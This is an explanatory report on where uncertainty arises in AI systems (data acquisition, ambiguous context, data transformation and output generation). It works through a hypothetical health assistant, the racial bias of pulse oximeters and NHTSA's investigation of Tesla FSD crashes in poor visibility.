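# Sources of uncertainty in AI systems: data acquisition, ambiguous context, data transformation and output generation

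## What is uncertainty in an AI system, and where does it arise?

An AI system is uncertain when the available information leaves more than one outcome or answer possible. Examples include a forecasting program that gives a 60% chance of rain and a speech recogniser that can't distinguish "fifteen" from "fifty" on a poor phone line. Statisticians and engineers were reporting uncertainty long before AI, usually with error bars. Uncertainty is harder to see in AI systems because most of them give the user a single fluent answer and omit the others that the same data would have supported.

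Accounts of uncertainty in AI systems often list four sources: incomplete or faulty data, situations that can be interpreted in more than one way, processing that alters the data, and the final step that turns a model's internal scores into an answer. They often add that the resulting erratic behaviour undermines users' trust. Checking that claim requires defining its terms first, and "uncertainty" alone has several competing definitions.

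Pang, Wittenbrink and Lodha (1996), in *Approaches to Uncertainty Visualization*, use "uncertainty" to cover statistical spread, errors, ranges, noise and missing data. Greis (2017) reviewed alternative definitions in *A Systematic Exploration of Uncertainty in Interactive Systems* and kept this broad usage. One alternative, from Walker and colleagues (2003), defines uncertainty as any departure from complete deterministic knowledge, an ideal they admitted is unattainable. Norton and colleagues (2006) objected to this definition from a social science perspective.

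The broad usage of "uncertainty" causes confusion because it includes error. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos light is in error even if its owner doesn't doubt it, and a blind guess about a coin toss is uncertain even when it turns out to be right. It is clearer to use "error" for the gap between an answer and the truth, and "uncertainty" for what the available information leaves undetermined.

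### Putting numbers on it

A patient using a hypothetical home health assistant clips an oximeter onto her finger. The device shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen her blood is carrying. She also describes aloud how she feels, and software transcribes her speech. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what words come next, then advises her whether to see a doctor.

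For one set of inputs, the model might assign a probability of 0.7 to "see a doctor today", 0.2 to "measure again tomorrow" and 0.1 to "no action needed". These numbers form a probability distribution, which gives each possible outcome a probability so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Variance describes how widely numbers spread around their average. It is the average of their squared distances from that average. Oximeter readings of 92, 93, 94, 95 and 96 percent have an average of 94 and a variance of 2. Readings of 90, 92, 94, 96 and 98 percent have the same average but a variance of 8, so any single reading deserves less weight.

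Advice is not a number, so it has no variance. For a choice among categories the usual measure is entropy, which describes how widely probability is spread over the possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, and entropy is measured in bits. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, and a 90/10 split gives about 0.47. The assistant's distribution above has an entropy of about 1.16 bits, compared with 1.58 for three equally likely pieces of advice.

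All of these figures can be badly wrong. A model can assign a probability of 0.99 to a false answer, and the entropy will be close to zero. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. In a well-calibrated system, about 80 of every 100 answers given at 80% confidence are correct. If only 60 are correct, the system is overconfident.

A single answer cannot show whether a system's confidence estimates are well calibrated, since a wrong answer given at 80% confidence may be one of the 20 in 100 expected to be wrong. Kläs (2018) explained in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* that evaluators therefore have to compare estimates with errors over a whole set of outcomes. Good calibration alone does not make a system useful. If 30 in every 100 users need a doctor, an assistant that shows every user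 a 30% chance of needing one is perfectly calibrated but does not help any of them.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

People who work on machine learning usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in outcomes that remains for the same inputs even if the true relation between inputs and outcomes is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

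In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) expressed the division statistically. They defined aleatoric uncertainty as $\mathrm{Var}(Y|x)$, the variance of the outcome $Y$ among cases that share the same recorded inputs $x$. All other uncertainty is epistemic. It includes model uncertainty, which arises when the chosen family of models doesn't contain the true relation between $x$ and $Y$, and estimation uncertainty, which arises because a finite set of examples determines a model's parameters only approximately.

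Their example is a fair die. To someone who measures nothing, the six faces are equally likely, and the variance of about 2.92 is entirely aleatoric because no number of past throws will reduce it. But a rolling die is a physical process, so someone who could measure its starting position and every rotation and movement could work out which face will land up, and the variance would fall to zero.

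In an intermediate case, an instrument shows only whether the die will land low (1, 2 or 3) or high (4, 5 or 6). Given that reading, the remaining variance is about 0.67. The other 2.25 came from not knowing whether the roll would be low or high, although an observer without the instrument would have attributed it to chance. The die is the same in all three cases and only the recorded inputs differ. Gruber and colleagues therefore concluded that one can separate the two kinds of uncertainty only relative to a particular model and dataset.

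The health assistant has the same problem. As Gruber and colleagues noted, what a mobile health device records depends on the wearer's physical state, which the device does not log. A patient who has just climbed the stairs and one who has sat in a chair all morning may produce the same readings but need different advice. Without a record of exertion, the difference between them appears random.

The distinction is still useful because it helps in deciding whether collecting more data is worth the money. Gruber and colleagues cited 2022 work by Nguyen and colleagues on choosing which examples to pay people to label. Labelling cases with high epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than labelling cases chosen at random or by entropy, while adding cases with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. Researchers disagree about how cleanly the two kinds of uncertainty can be measured separately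 in a working system.

### Four sources, one patient

Uncertainty is divided into two kinds by whether it can be reduced, and into four sources by where it arises in the pipeline, the chain of steps from collecting data to delivering an output. Any of the four sources could change what the assistant advises.

Data acquisition is how data enter the system, through sensors, records, users' input, and labels, which are the correct answers people attach to training examples. If the patient's hands are cold, the oximeter might show 91 percent instead of the 95 it would show on a warm finger. The assistant would then advise her to see a doctor when she doesn't need to, even if every later step worked perfectly.

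Now suppose the input is accurate. The patient mentions a cough and some breathlessness, then adds, "It gets worse when I lie down." If "it" is the breathlessness, she should probably call a doctor soon, since that can point to heart trouble. If "it" is the cough, she may have an ordinary cold. This is ambiguous context, a situation or request with more than one possible interpretation, each calling for a different response. A better microphone would not help, because the words themselves are ambiguous. She could quickly clarify what she meant if the assistant were built to ask.

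Data transformation is any change to data before the model uses them, such as conversion, compression, transcription or summarisation. For example, a patient might say she has had no chest pain, but the speech recognition software leaves out the "no". The model then receives a clear statement that she has had chest pain. Unless the system keeps the recording or passes on the software's confidence score for each word, there is no sign that the transcript might be wrong.

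Output generation, the last source, can add uncertainty even when the reading, its meaning and the transcript are all sound. This step turns a model's internal scores into the answer or action the user sees. Suppose the model scores "see a doctor today" at 0.55 and "measure again tomorrow" at 0.45. If the software always prints the higher-scoring advice, the patient gets a firm instruction even though the scores were close. If it picks at random in proportion to the scores, she may get a different instruction when she asks again.

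The boundaries between these sources are not sharp. Ambiguous context can be present before anyone switches the system on, so it isn't a step in the process. A transcript fits better under transformation than acquisition, because the software changed sound that already existed as data, but it could count as acquisition because the symptoms enter the system through speech.

A more serious gap is that the list has no separate category for the learned model. The model might have learned from very few patients with chronic lung disease, for some of whom a reading of 91 is normal. It is more useful to place this problem, and other gaps in what a model has learned, under output generation than under acquisition. The shortage began with the training data, but it does no harm until the model has to produce an answer for such a patient, and that answer can look as certain as any other.

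### Where the list comes from

Researchers were sorting uncertainty by stage before the current generation of AI. Pang, Wittenbrink and Lodha's 1996 report was about scientific visualization, the drawing of pictures from measurements and simulations. They thought most such pictures left out how uncertain the underlying data were. To show what was missing, they divided the work into acquisition, transformation and visualization, and listed the ways each stage adds uncertainty. The article version appeared in *The Visual Computer* (Pang, Wittenbrink and Lodha, 1997).

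Much of what Pang and colleagues listed under the first two stages also applies to AI. Results vary between repeated measurements, between people, and when the same person repeats a task. Transformation could be as simple as converting units or as complex as fusing several kinds of data into a new one, and it could happen without the knowledge of the person making the picture. Pang and colleagues also saw that transformation can happen at any point from acquisition to display.

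Their third stage, drawing the picture, is less obvious as a source of uncertainty because it looks like neutral reporting. Different methods of rendering the same three-dimensional data produce slightly different images, and small differences in how a program traces a flow can sometimes produce drastically different ones. An AI system's last step is very similar because two settings of the same software can turn identical scores into different advice.

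Their three stages leave out ambiguity, which was a central problem for people building context-aware devices. These devices adjust their behaviour to the situation their sensors suggest, such as a phone that silences itself in a meeting. *Verification of uncertain context based on a theory of context spaces* (2007) addresses both inaccurate or unreliable sensors and ambiguity in the situations inferred from them. The ambiguity can persist after engineers have dealt with the sensor problems. A phone may correctly detect that six people are sitting in a room without being able to determine whether they are in a meeting or at lunch.

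Greis's 2017 catalogue of uncertainties is similar to the fourfold list but has more divisions. She looked for uncertainty in each of the eight parts of a standard description of how a person and a computer interact. Her examples include a user who guesses the weight of a meal, a text box that accepts only certain kinds of entry, an outdated currency rate and a voice command that the software recognizes incorrectly. She also includes the user's education and culture, which a list of technical stages leaves out.

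A year later Kläs and Vollmer proposed a scheme made for learned models. Kläs summarised it in the 2018 overview as three layers, like those of an onion:

- **Model fit** is the uncertainty that remains because the model only approximates the true relation, even on good data of the intended kind.
- **Data quality** adds the uncertainty from poor input, such as a blurred or badly lit photograph.
- **Scope compliance** concerns whether anyone is using the model outside the setting for which its developers built and tested it. A program tested on German traffic signs and then used on American roads fails here, however sharp the pictures.

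Separating the first two layers is useful in practice because information that doesn't help a model make a prediction can still help in judging whether to trust it. Knowing that a photograph has low resolution doesn't help a model recognise what is in it, so training may discard that information, but low resolution is a good reason to doubt the result. The third layer shows a weakness in the fourfold list. If a family uses the health assistant on a child when its makers tested it only on adults, the reading may be exact, the words clear and the transcript accurate, but the model doesn't match the patient. The list can only classify this problem as a gap in the model.

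Classifications of uncertainty have differed over where the model belongs. Pang and colleagues treated numerical models as a source of data, under acquisition. Sacha, Senaratne and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Uncertainty, Awareness, and Trust in Visual Analytics*, made model building and model use separate stages between the data and the display. Uchiyama, Spyratos and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Actionable Knowledge in the Presence of Uncertainty*, returned to three stages (collection, integration and storage, and the extraction of knowledge) and separately listed incomplete information, ambiguity, noise and random processes as what makes a domain uncertain. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 2* groups the sources under environment, models, functions, goals and resources, though a badly specified goal doesn't clearly fit any of the four sources in this report's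 title.

The exact list of data acquisition, ambiguous context, data transformation and output generation seems to have no single author. It appears to combine ideas from different fields. Data acquisition and data transformation match the first two stages in Pang and colleagues, and output generation replaces their visualization stage. Ambiguity was already a familiar problem in context-aware computing. These separate origins explain why ambiguous context is a condition while the other three items are steps. The list works well enough as a checklist for following a piece of information through a system, but it is not a complete theory.

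### Erratic behaviour, trust and reliance

Being wrong is a different fault from being erratic, which means producing output that changes between repeated runs or similar cases in ways the user cannot foresee. Uchiyama and colleagues made a related distinction for signals between random errors, which follow no pattern, and systematic errors, which have a consistent pattern or bias. They added a third type, transient errors, which come and go with sudden changes in the system or its surroundings.

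An oximeter that always reads three points low has a constant error. Such an error may do more harm than an erratic one, because repeating the measurement will not reveal it. But a patient who learns of it can add three to each reading and keep using the device. She can't make a similar correction if an AI system's advice switches between "see a doctor" and "rest at home" for no reason she can discover.

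An uncertain AI system can still behave consistently. The assistant with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 is almost as uncertain between two answers as a system can be, but if it always prints the higher-scoring one, it will give the same advice every time it receives the same inputs. Advice can also change often when the system contains no randomness. A fixed rule that recommends a doctor below 93 percent will repeatedly change its advice to a patient whose readings hover between 92 and 93. The popular claim that uncertainty reduces trust in AI systems by making them erratic can therefore fail at its first step, whether or not erratic behaviour reduces trust.

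The second link depends on what "trust" means. Trust here is a user's attitude that the system will serve them well, while reliance is the user's behavior in accepting or rejecting its output. The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that one philosophical usage reserves "trust" for people and uses "reliance" for objects. It still applies "trust" to AI, partly because users so often treat these systems as if they were people.

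How much someone trusts an AI system doesn't always match how much they rely on it. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of decision aids for gig drivers, notes that someone may trust an aid in general but hold back from using it in a particularly uncertain situation, where a bad outcome seems more likely. The patient might think well of her assistant but ignore it on the day her chest hurts. She might also distrust it thoroughly but follow its advice at two in the morning because there is nobody else to ask. A questionnaire about her confidence in the assistant would measure her attitude, but only a record of what she did with its advice would show whether she relied on it.

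## What goes wrong when the data are incomplete or wrongly measured?

Data acquisition can fail because nobody recorded a variable that matters, because the inputs or the labels are wrong, or because whole cases are missing. Gruber and colleagues worked out mathematically how each defect affects a model's predictions. Some defects make the predictions vaguer than they need to be, while others make them wrong but confident. Collecting more data of the same kind usually doesn't fix either problem.

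### A variable nobody recorded

Suppose 20% of the patients who use the home health assistant have a chronic lung disease that their records don't mention. Half of them will need a doctor within the week, compared with only 5% of the other patients. If the two groups look alike in every input the assistant receives, the best it can do is give everyone the average risk, which is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.

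That answer is perfectly calibrated, although no patient in the example has a risk of 14%.

The law of total variance gives the share of the uncertainty that comes from the missing variable. Let $x$ be the recorded inputs, $Z$ the unrecorded variable and $Y$ the outcome, which is 1 if the patient needs a doctor and 0 if not:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y|x) = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y|x,Z)\big] + E\big[(E(Y|x,Z) - E(Y|x))^2\big]$$

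$E$ stands for an average. The first term on the right is the average variance within the groups. The second is the average squared distance between each group's own risk and the overall risk. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the total here is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204. It splits as follows:

| Group | Share of patients | Risk | Variance within the group | Squared distance from 0.14 |
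|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease | 20% | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.1296 |
| No lung disease | 80% | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0081 |
| Weighted average | | 0.14 | 0.0880 | 0.0324 |

A little over a quarter of the variance, 0.0324 out of 0.1204, exists only because the records omit the disease. That part would disappear if the records included the disease, but not if they merely covered another million patients without it.

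The assistant's figures imply a variance of 0.1204 for every patient. The real variance for patients with lung disease is 0.25, so the assistant is overconfident about them and understates their risk by 36 percentage points. The real variance for everyone else is 0.0475, so the assistant is underconfident about them and overstates their risk by 9 points. Gruber and colleagues showed that with yes-or-no outcomes, errors in confidence and errors in risk generally occur together, because a single probability determines both the average and the variance.

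When the outcome is a number, estimates can be right on average but have the wrong spread. For example, software might estimate true blood oxygen from two types of oximeter, used equally often, without a record of which type took each reading. Both types are right on average, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of their errors is 1 point for the first and 3 points for the second. The pooled variance is 5, so the software would put a 90% interval of about 3.7 points on either side of each reading. That interval would contain the true value almost every time for the first type, but only about 78% of the time for the second.

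Even if someone had recorded which device was used, training would probably have discarded that information, as it may discard a photograph's resolution. Gruber and colleagues made the same point about the identity of data labelers, some of whom are more reliable than others.

A bigger model doesn't solve the problem either. A network with unlimited capacity, trained on data from unlimited patients, would still give 14% to everyone in the example, because that is the correct answer given its inputs. Some researchers have argued that one can ignore model uncertainty when using deep neural networks, since these can approximate almost any relation between inputs and outcomes. Gruber and colleagues objected that this assumes all the relevant inputs are present and free of error.

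### Errors in the inputs

A variable can also be in the records but wrong. Let $Z$ now be the true oxygen level and $x$ the reading on the display. If the reading tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know the true level, the variance becomes:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y|x) = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y|Z)\,|\,x\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y|Z]\,|\,x\big)$$

The first term is roughly the uncertainty that would remain with a perfect instrument. The second arises because different true oxygen levels, which carry different risks, can produce the same reading. For example, a reading of 93 might be equally likely to come from a patient whose oxygen is truly low, who has a 60% chance of needing a doctor, and from one whose oxygen is normal, who has a 10% chance. From the reading alone, the assistant can only give the average, 35%. The variance of the outcome is 0.2275, of which the faulty measurement contributes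 0.0625.

This has the same form as the calculation for the lung disease. Gruber and colleagues described an unrecorded variable as the limiting case of a badly measured one. As the noise grows, the reading carries less information, until it is no more useful than a missing value. Meanwhile, training shifts weight to other inputs that are related to the true value. For instance, a model trained on noisy oximeter readings might depend more on pulse rate.

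That adjustment is sensible while the oximeters stay noisy. If the clinic later buys better ones, the model will give their readings too little weight. Gruber and colleagues noted that, in prediction, correcting for input errors is mainly of interest when the training data were noisy and the data in use are clean, as here.

A constant measurement error may do little harm. If every oximeter reads three points low, both in training and in use, the model learns to allow for it. Errors do more harm when, as with real oximeters, their size varies from patient to patient and nothing in the inputs reveals it.

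### Random noise, systematic error and skin tone

Averaging several readings reduces random error but not systematic error. If a device reads $b$ points too high on average, and its readings scatter around that average with a standard deviation of $s$, then the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average of $n$ independent readings is:

$$\sqrt{b^2 + s^2/n}$$

With $b$ = 1.5 and $s$ = 2, a single reading has a typical error of 2.5 points. Averaging 16 readings reduces this to about 1.6, and no number of readings will bring it below 1.5. The improvement to 1.6 requires the errors to be independent, which they may not be in ten readings in a row from the same cold finger.

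Skin pigment causes a systematic error in oximeters, which compare how much red and infrared light the blood absorbs. These amounts depend on how much oxygen the blood carries. In experiments on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment weakened both the red-light signal's response to changes in oxygen and the oximeter's output. According to the abstract, the error in patients is an overestimate that grows as oxygen levels fall, so it is largest when an accurate reading matters most.

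In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service in England had supplied to covid patients for use at home. They recruited 903 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units. Staff took oximeter readings immediately before drawing arterial blood, and a laboratory instrument then measured the oxygen in the blood directly, which gave 11,018 pairs of measurements. Martin and colleagues measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, whereas many earlier studies had used race or ethnicity as a stand-in.

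On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin. This difference matters because the home scheme used thresholds only two points apart. It advised patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. When a patient's true level was 92% or below, the device showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin. Patients with these readings should have gone to hospital, but under the scheme's thresholds they would not have been advised to seek any help.

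False alarms, however, were less common on darker skin. An upward shift in the readings would have this effect, whereas extra random noise would tend to increase both false alarms and missed cases.

All the participants were on ventilators and trained staff placed the devices, so the exact rates may differ at home. But earlier work found a difference in the same direction. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of patients whose oximeters showed 92% to 96%. The true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients.

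Oximeter bias gives the health assistant a wrong reading, and the size of the error depends on skin tone, which the assistant doesn't record. Patients with different skin tones can have the same reading of 95% but different true oxygen levels on average, and the assistant gives them the same advice with the same confidence.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has been slow to change its rules on testing oximeters across skin tones. Its 2013 guidance recommended testing them on people with diverse skin tones but did not require it. According to Sleep Review, a team led by Johns Hopkins researchers searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance. A maker may have tested for skin colour even if the summary doesn't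 mention it, but a buyer can't tell from the summary.

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a replacement, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft of non-binding recommendations. Healthcare Dive reported that the draft recommends that makers test their devices across the range of skin pigmentation, and that devices which perform comparably across that range carry a prominent statement to that effect. It was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had made the final version a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, meaning the agency will publish it if resources permit.

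### Wrong labels

Labeling errors in training data generally don't cancel out, even when they are random.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients need a doctor, and the people who label the records get 5% of cases wrong, both among patients who need a doctor and among those who don't. They will mark 5 of the 100 as not needing a doctor and 45 of the other 900 as needing one, because the second group is larger. The labels now show 95 + 45 = 140 patients in need of a doctor, so the model learns a rate of 14% when the true rate is 10%.

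Gruber and colleagues derived the general rule, which is that the learned rate equals the true rate plus the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. If the true rate is $p$ and a fraction $c$ of the labels in each group is wrong, the learned rate is:

$$p(1-c) + (1-p)c = p + c(1-2p)$$

For any $c$ above zero, the error is zero only when the true rate $p$ is one half, and it grows as $p$ moves away from one half. With 5% of labels wrong, a true rate of 1% becomes 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate, while a true rate of 90% becomes 86%. Careless labelling therefore most distorts the estimated rates of rare conditions, which are the subject of a good deal of medical AI.

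More data do not help here. With a million records, the model would estimate 14% very precisely, but that number would still be wrong. Testing would not reveal the problem either if the same labellers had labelled the test cases, because about 14% of those patients would also carry the label "needs a doctor".

The assistant that had no record of lung disease also answered 14%, but in that case 14% was the true average. A user cannot tell from the number alone which situation applies.

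All of this assumes that each case has one correct label. But people can reasonably disagree about the label, and then there may be no single true rate to recover.

### Missing records

Some patients are missing from the data entirely. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 patients need a doctor, but that these patients are often too ill to log their readings, so only half of them are recorded. Of the other 900, 90% are recorded. The dataset then contains 50 patients who need a doctor and 810 who don't, so the apparent rate of patients needing a doctor is 50/860, or 5.8%, instead of 10%.

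The general result follows from Bayes' rule. Let $R = 1$ mean that a case is in the records. Then:

$$P(y\,|\,x, R=1) = \frac{P(R=1\,|\,y,x)}{P(R=1\,|\,x)} \; P(y\,|\,x)$$

Gruber and colleagues call the fraction the bias factor. It is the chance of recording a patient with outcome $y$ divided by the chance of recording any patient with the same inputs. In the example, the factor for sick patients is 0.50/0.86 = 0.58, and multiplying 10% by it gives 5.8%.

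If the sick and the well were equally likely to be recorded, the factor would be 1 and the dataset would give the right rate however many patients were missing. Losing half the patients at random leaves 50 sick patients out of 500, still 10%, though the smaller sample makes the estimate less precise. The biased dataset is missing only 140 of the 1,000 patients, yet it gives a badly wrong rate. The percentage of missing records is easy to report but is a poor guide to the error, because judging the error requires knowing why the records are missing.

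Statisticians call data "missing at random" when their absence depends only on observed values. Gruber and colleagues warned that the name is less reassuring than it sounds. For prediction from complete records, the important condition is that the outcome does not affect who gets recorded among patients with the same inputs. Data being missing at random is neither sufficient nor necessary for that condition to hold.

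Records with missing values can cause the same bias. If a patient's file lacks one blood pressure reading, most statistical software drops the whole file by default. The model then learns only from patients with complete files, who may well be healthier or have more time. Engineers can fill in the gaps with estimates instead, but that alters the data and carries other risks.

### Cameras that lose sight of the road

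Poor sensing may have contributed to a death involving the driver assistance system that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from using both cameras and radar to using cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust degrade camera images, so Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

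The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, when it summarised its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA had identified nine incidents, in which one person was killed and one injured. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses also revealed other similar crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

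The cameras supplied a poor picture of the road, which is an input error, and the software that should have detected this did so too late or not at all. The second failure is arguably more serious, since a driver who knows that the cameras are impaired can take over. In its letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware of the problem.

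Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. Tesla has also said that a newer method of processing camera signals eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know which cars had the updated system.

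The investigation's own crash data may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine is better read as a minimum. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far people drove with FSD switched on, and the July letter asks Tesla for the monthly mileage.

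In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The opening document, NHTSA (2026), focuses on whether FSD can detect reduced visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* reported that the scope grew from 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles. In its July letter, NHTSA also demanded everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the website Electrek, gave Tesla's deadline as 12 August. It described an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

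The case still appeared to be open in late 2026. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) treated it as unresolved on 5 December, but an AI system wrote that article, so it is weak evidence. In its July letter, NHTSA still called the defect "alleged". The agency had not established that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy for a missing variable is to record it. In the lung disease example, asking the patient one extra question would remove 0.0324 of the variance and correct the risk estimate for everyone. Gruber and colleagues argued that calling some uncertainty "irreducible" makes people forget this option, when the word usually means only that more cases of the same kind won't reduce it. Before the data are collected, researchers can still decide what to measure. Knowing which question to ask is difficult, and takes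 knowledge of lung disease more than of machine learning.

A second sensor helps only if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. All five of the oximeters that Martin and colleagues tested read higher on darker skin, so a patient who checked one against another could find that they agreed closely but were wrong in the same direction. A sensor that works on a different principle is more useful. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of people whose breathing is repeatedly disturbed during sleep. Doctors often count a disturbance only if blood oxygen falls by at least 4%. About 20% fewer of the disturbances seen in airflow met that standard in Black participants than in white ones. Scoring by heart rate showed no comparable gap.

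Different types of sensors will sometimes disagree, and the system then needs a rule for what to do. According to 试驾备忘录, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the camera-only design by saying that conflicting signals confuse the system and create more risk than a single type of sensor. This argument has some merit if the car has to pick one sensor and carry on. But a conflict between radar and camera in fog is also evidence that one of them has failed, and a car with only cameras has to detect the failure from the same images that the fog has spoiled. Many Chinese carmakers have instead added lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

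Replacing the sensor may work even better. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, separated the average error of existing oximeters from their random scatter and modelled how the two together produce missed cases. They argued that single-wavelength light sources could minimise the error due to pigment, since the sources in commercial oximeters emit a mixture of wavelengths. A pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, found almost no difference by skin tone using a prototype laser device. The FDA had not approved the prototype for clinical use.

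Adjusting the reading in software would be cheaper, but the assistant would need the patient's skin tone and the size of the error for that particular device, which differed considerably among the five models in the English study. Ali Azarbarzin, the sleep study's first author, said his team wanted measurements that are accurate for all patients and was not proposing different diagnostic thresholds by race.

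Repeated measurement reduces random error but, as the formula above shows, not systematic error. One possible remedy is to check a patient's oximeter once against a blood sample and trust it afterwards. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* examined a similar approach in US veterans' hospitals. When a recent oximeter reading had agreed well with the blood test, a later normal reading was somewhat reassuring for white patients but less so for Black patients, because their readings were both more biased and less precise.

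Reversing the calculation can sometimes correct for wrong labels and missing records. If carefully rechecking a sample of cases shows that 5% of the labels are wrong in each group, the true rate is (0.14 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10), which gives the original 10%. If sick patients have a 50% chance of being recorded and others 90%, counting each recorded sick patient twice and each of the others 1.11 times restores the original 100 and 900. Both corrections need numbers that the faulty dataset doesn't contain, so someone has to relabel cases more carefully or find out what happened to the patients who stopped logging their readings. If the error rates differ between types of patient, a single correction for everyone will be wrong for most of them.

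When the input can't be improved, the system can decline to act on it. Machine-learning researchers call this a reject option. Usually, the model withholds a prediction and issues a warning when its confidence falls below a set level. The assistant could respond to a weak signal by asking the patient to warm her hands and try again. But this works only for defects that lower the model's confidence or leave another visible trace. The patients with unrecorded lung disease get the same 14% as everyone else, so no confidence threshold can separate them. Similarly, an oximeter reading that is two points too high because of skin tone looks the same as an accurate reading.

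A system that declines to act also passes the problem to someone else, who must be able to deal with it. A patient at home can usually wait ten minutes or ring a clinic, and FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* advises people to track how they feel and not rely on the device alone. A driver warned a second before a crash has no time to wait or get help.

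## What happens when the context has more than one reading?

A patient tells a health assistant, "I took two this morning." The microphone recorded every word and the transcript is exact, but she could mean two tablets or two oximeter readings.

One way to recognise ambiguity is to ask whether the right response would still be unclear if every word and sensor value were correct. The test isn't exact, because what the patient meant is statistically an unrecorded variable like any other, and the law of total variance applies to it just as it did to the lung disease. But no chart or sensor contains what the patient meant, while the patient can usually explain it in two words.

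### Kinds of ambiguity

A situation is ambiguous when the system cannot distinguish it from another that needs a different response. For example, a patient who has just climbed the stairs can look the same to the system as one who has sat in a chair all morning.

An ambiguous reference is a word or phrase that could refer to more than one thing, such as "two" in the patient's message. An underspecified request has a clear meaning but leaves out information needed for a sensible answer. For example, the answer to "Can I go for a run?" depends on how far she means to run and what her doctor told her last week.

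Sometimes all of this is clear and competent people still disagree about the answer. Given the same reading of 93 and the same history, one doctor might see the patient today while another would wait.

These cases need different remedies. Another sensor may show which patient has just climbed the stairs, and asking the user will settle most unclear references and requests, but neither will resolve the disagreement between the two doctors.

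### Devices that guess the situation

Ambiguity does not always matter to a context-aware device, such as a phone that silences itself in meetings. In *On Uncertainty in Context-Aware Computing*, Padovitz, Loke and Zaslavsky (2004) noted that two situations with similar sensor values cause little trouble if both call for much the same behaviour, but that they often trigger different or even opposite rules. Their example is an office where only a thin wall separates the meeting room from the dining room.

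Bayes' rule shows when more sensing helps. Let $A$ be "in a meeting", $B$ "at lunch" and $s$ the sensor reading:

$$\frac{P(A|s)}{P(B|s)} = \frac{P(s|A)}{P(s|B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If the reading is equally likely in both situations, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Once a phone has correctly counted six people around a table, counting them again won't help it tell a meeting from a lunch. A different kind of evidence, such as a calendar entry, can help. If the entry is nine times as likely for a meeting as for a lunch, even odds become 9 to 1, and the probability of a meeting rises from 50% to 90%.

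Padovitz and colleagues built a prototype that corrected a person's sensed location using the time, the person's schedule, and signs of light, movement and computer use in each room. When the sensed position was implausible, for example outside any valid area, the software tried other positions within about seven metres and chose the nearest one that fitted a situation the other evidence supported. In 100 simulated runs, this reduced the average location error.

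The same method can also make the error worse. Suppose someone is standing in the corridor at lunchtime with no meeting scheduled, and the sensor reports an impossible location for him. Everything except his location fits "at lunch", so the software moves him into the dining room, further from where he is. The test also somewhat favoured the method, since the researchers wrote both the rules and the simulated behaviour, although they made the simulated person break the pattern occasionally.

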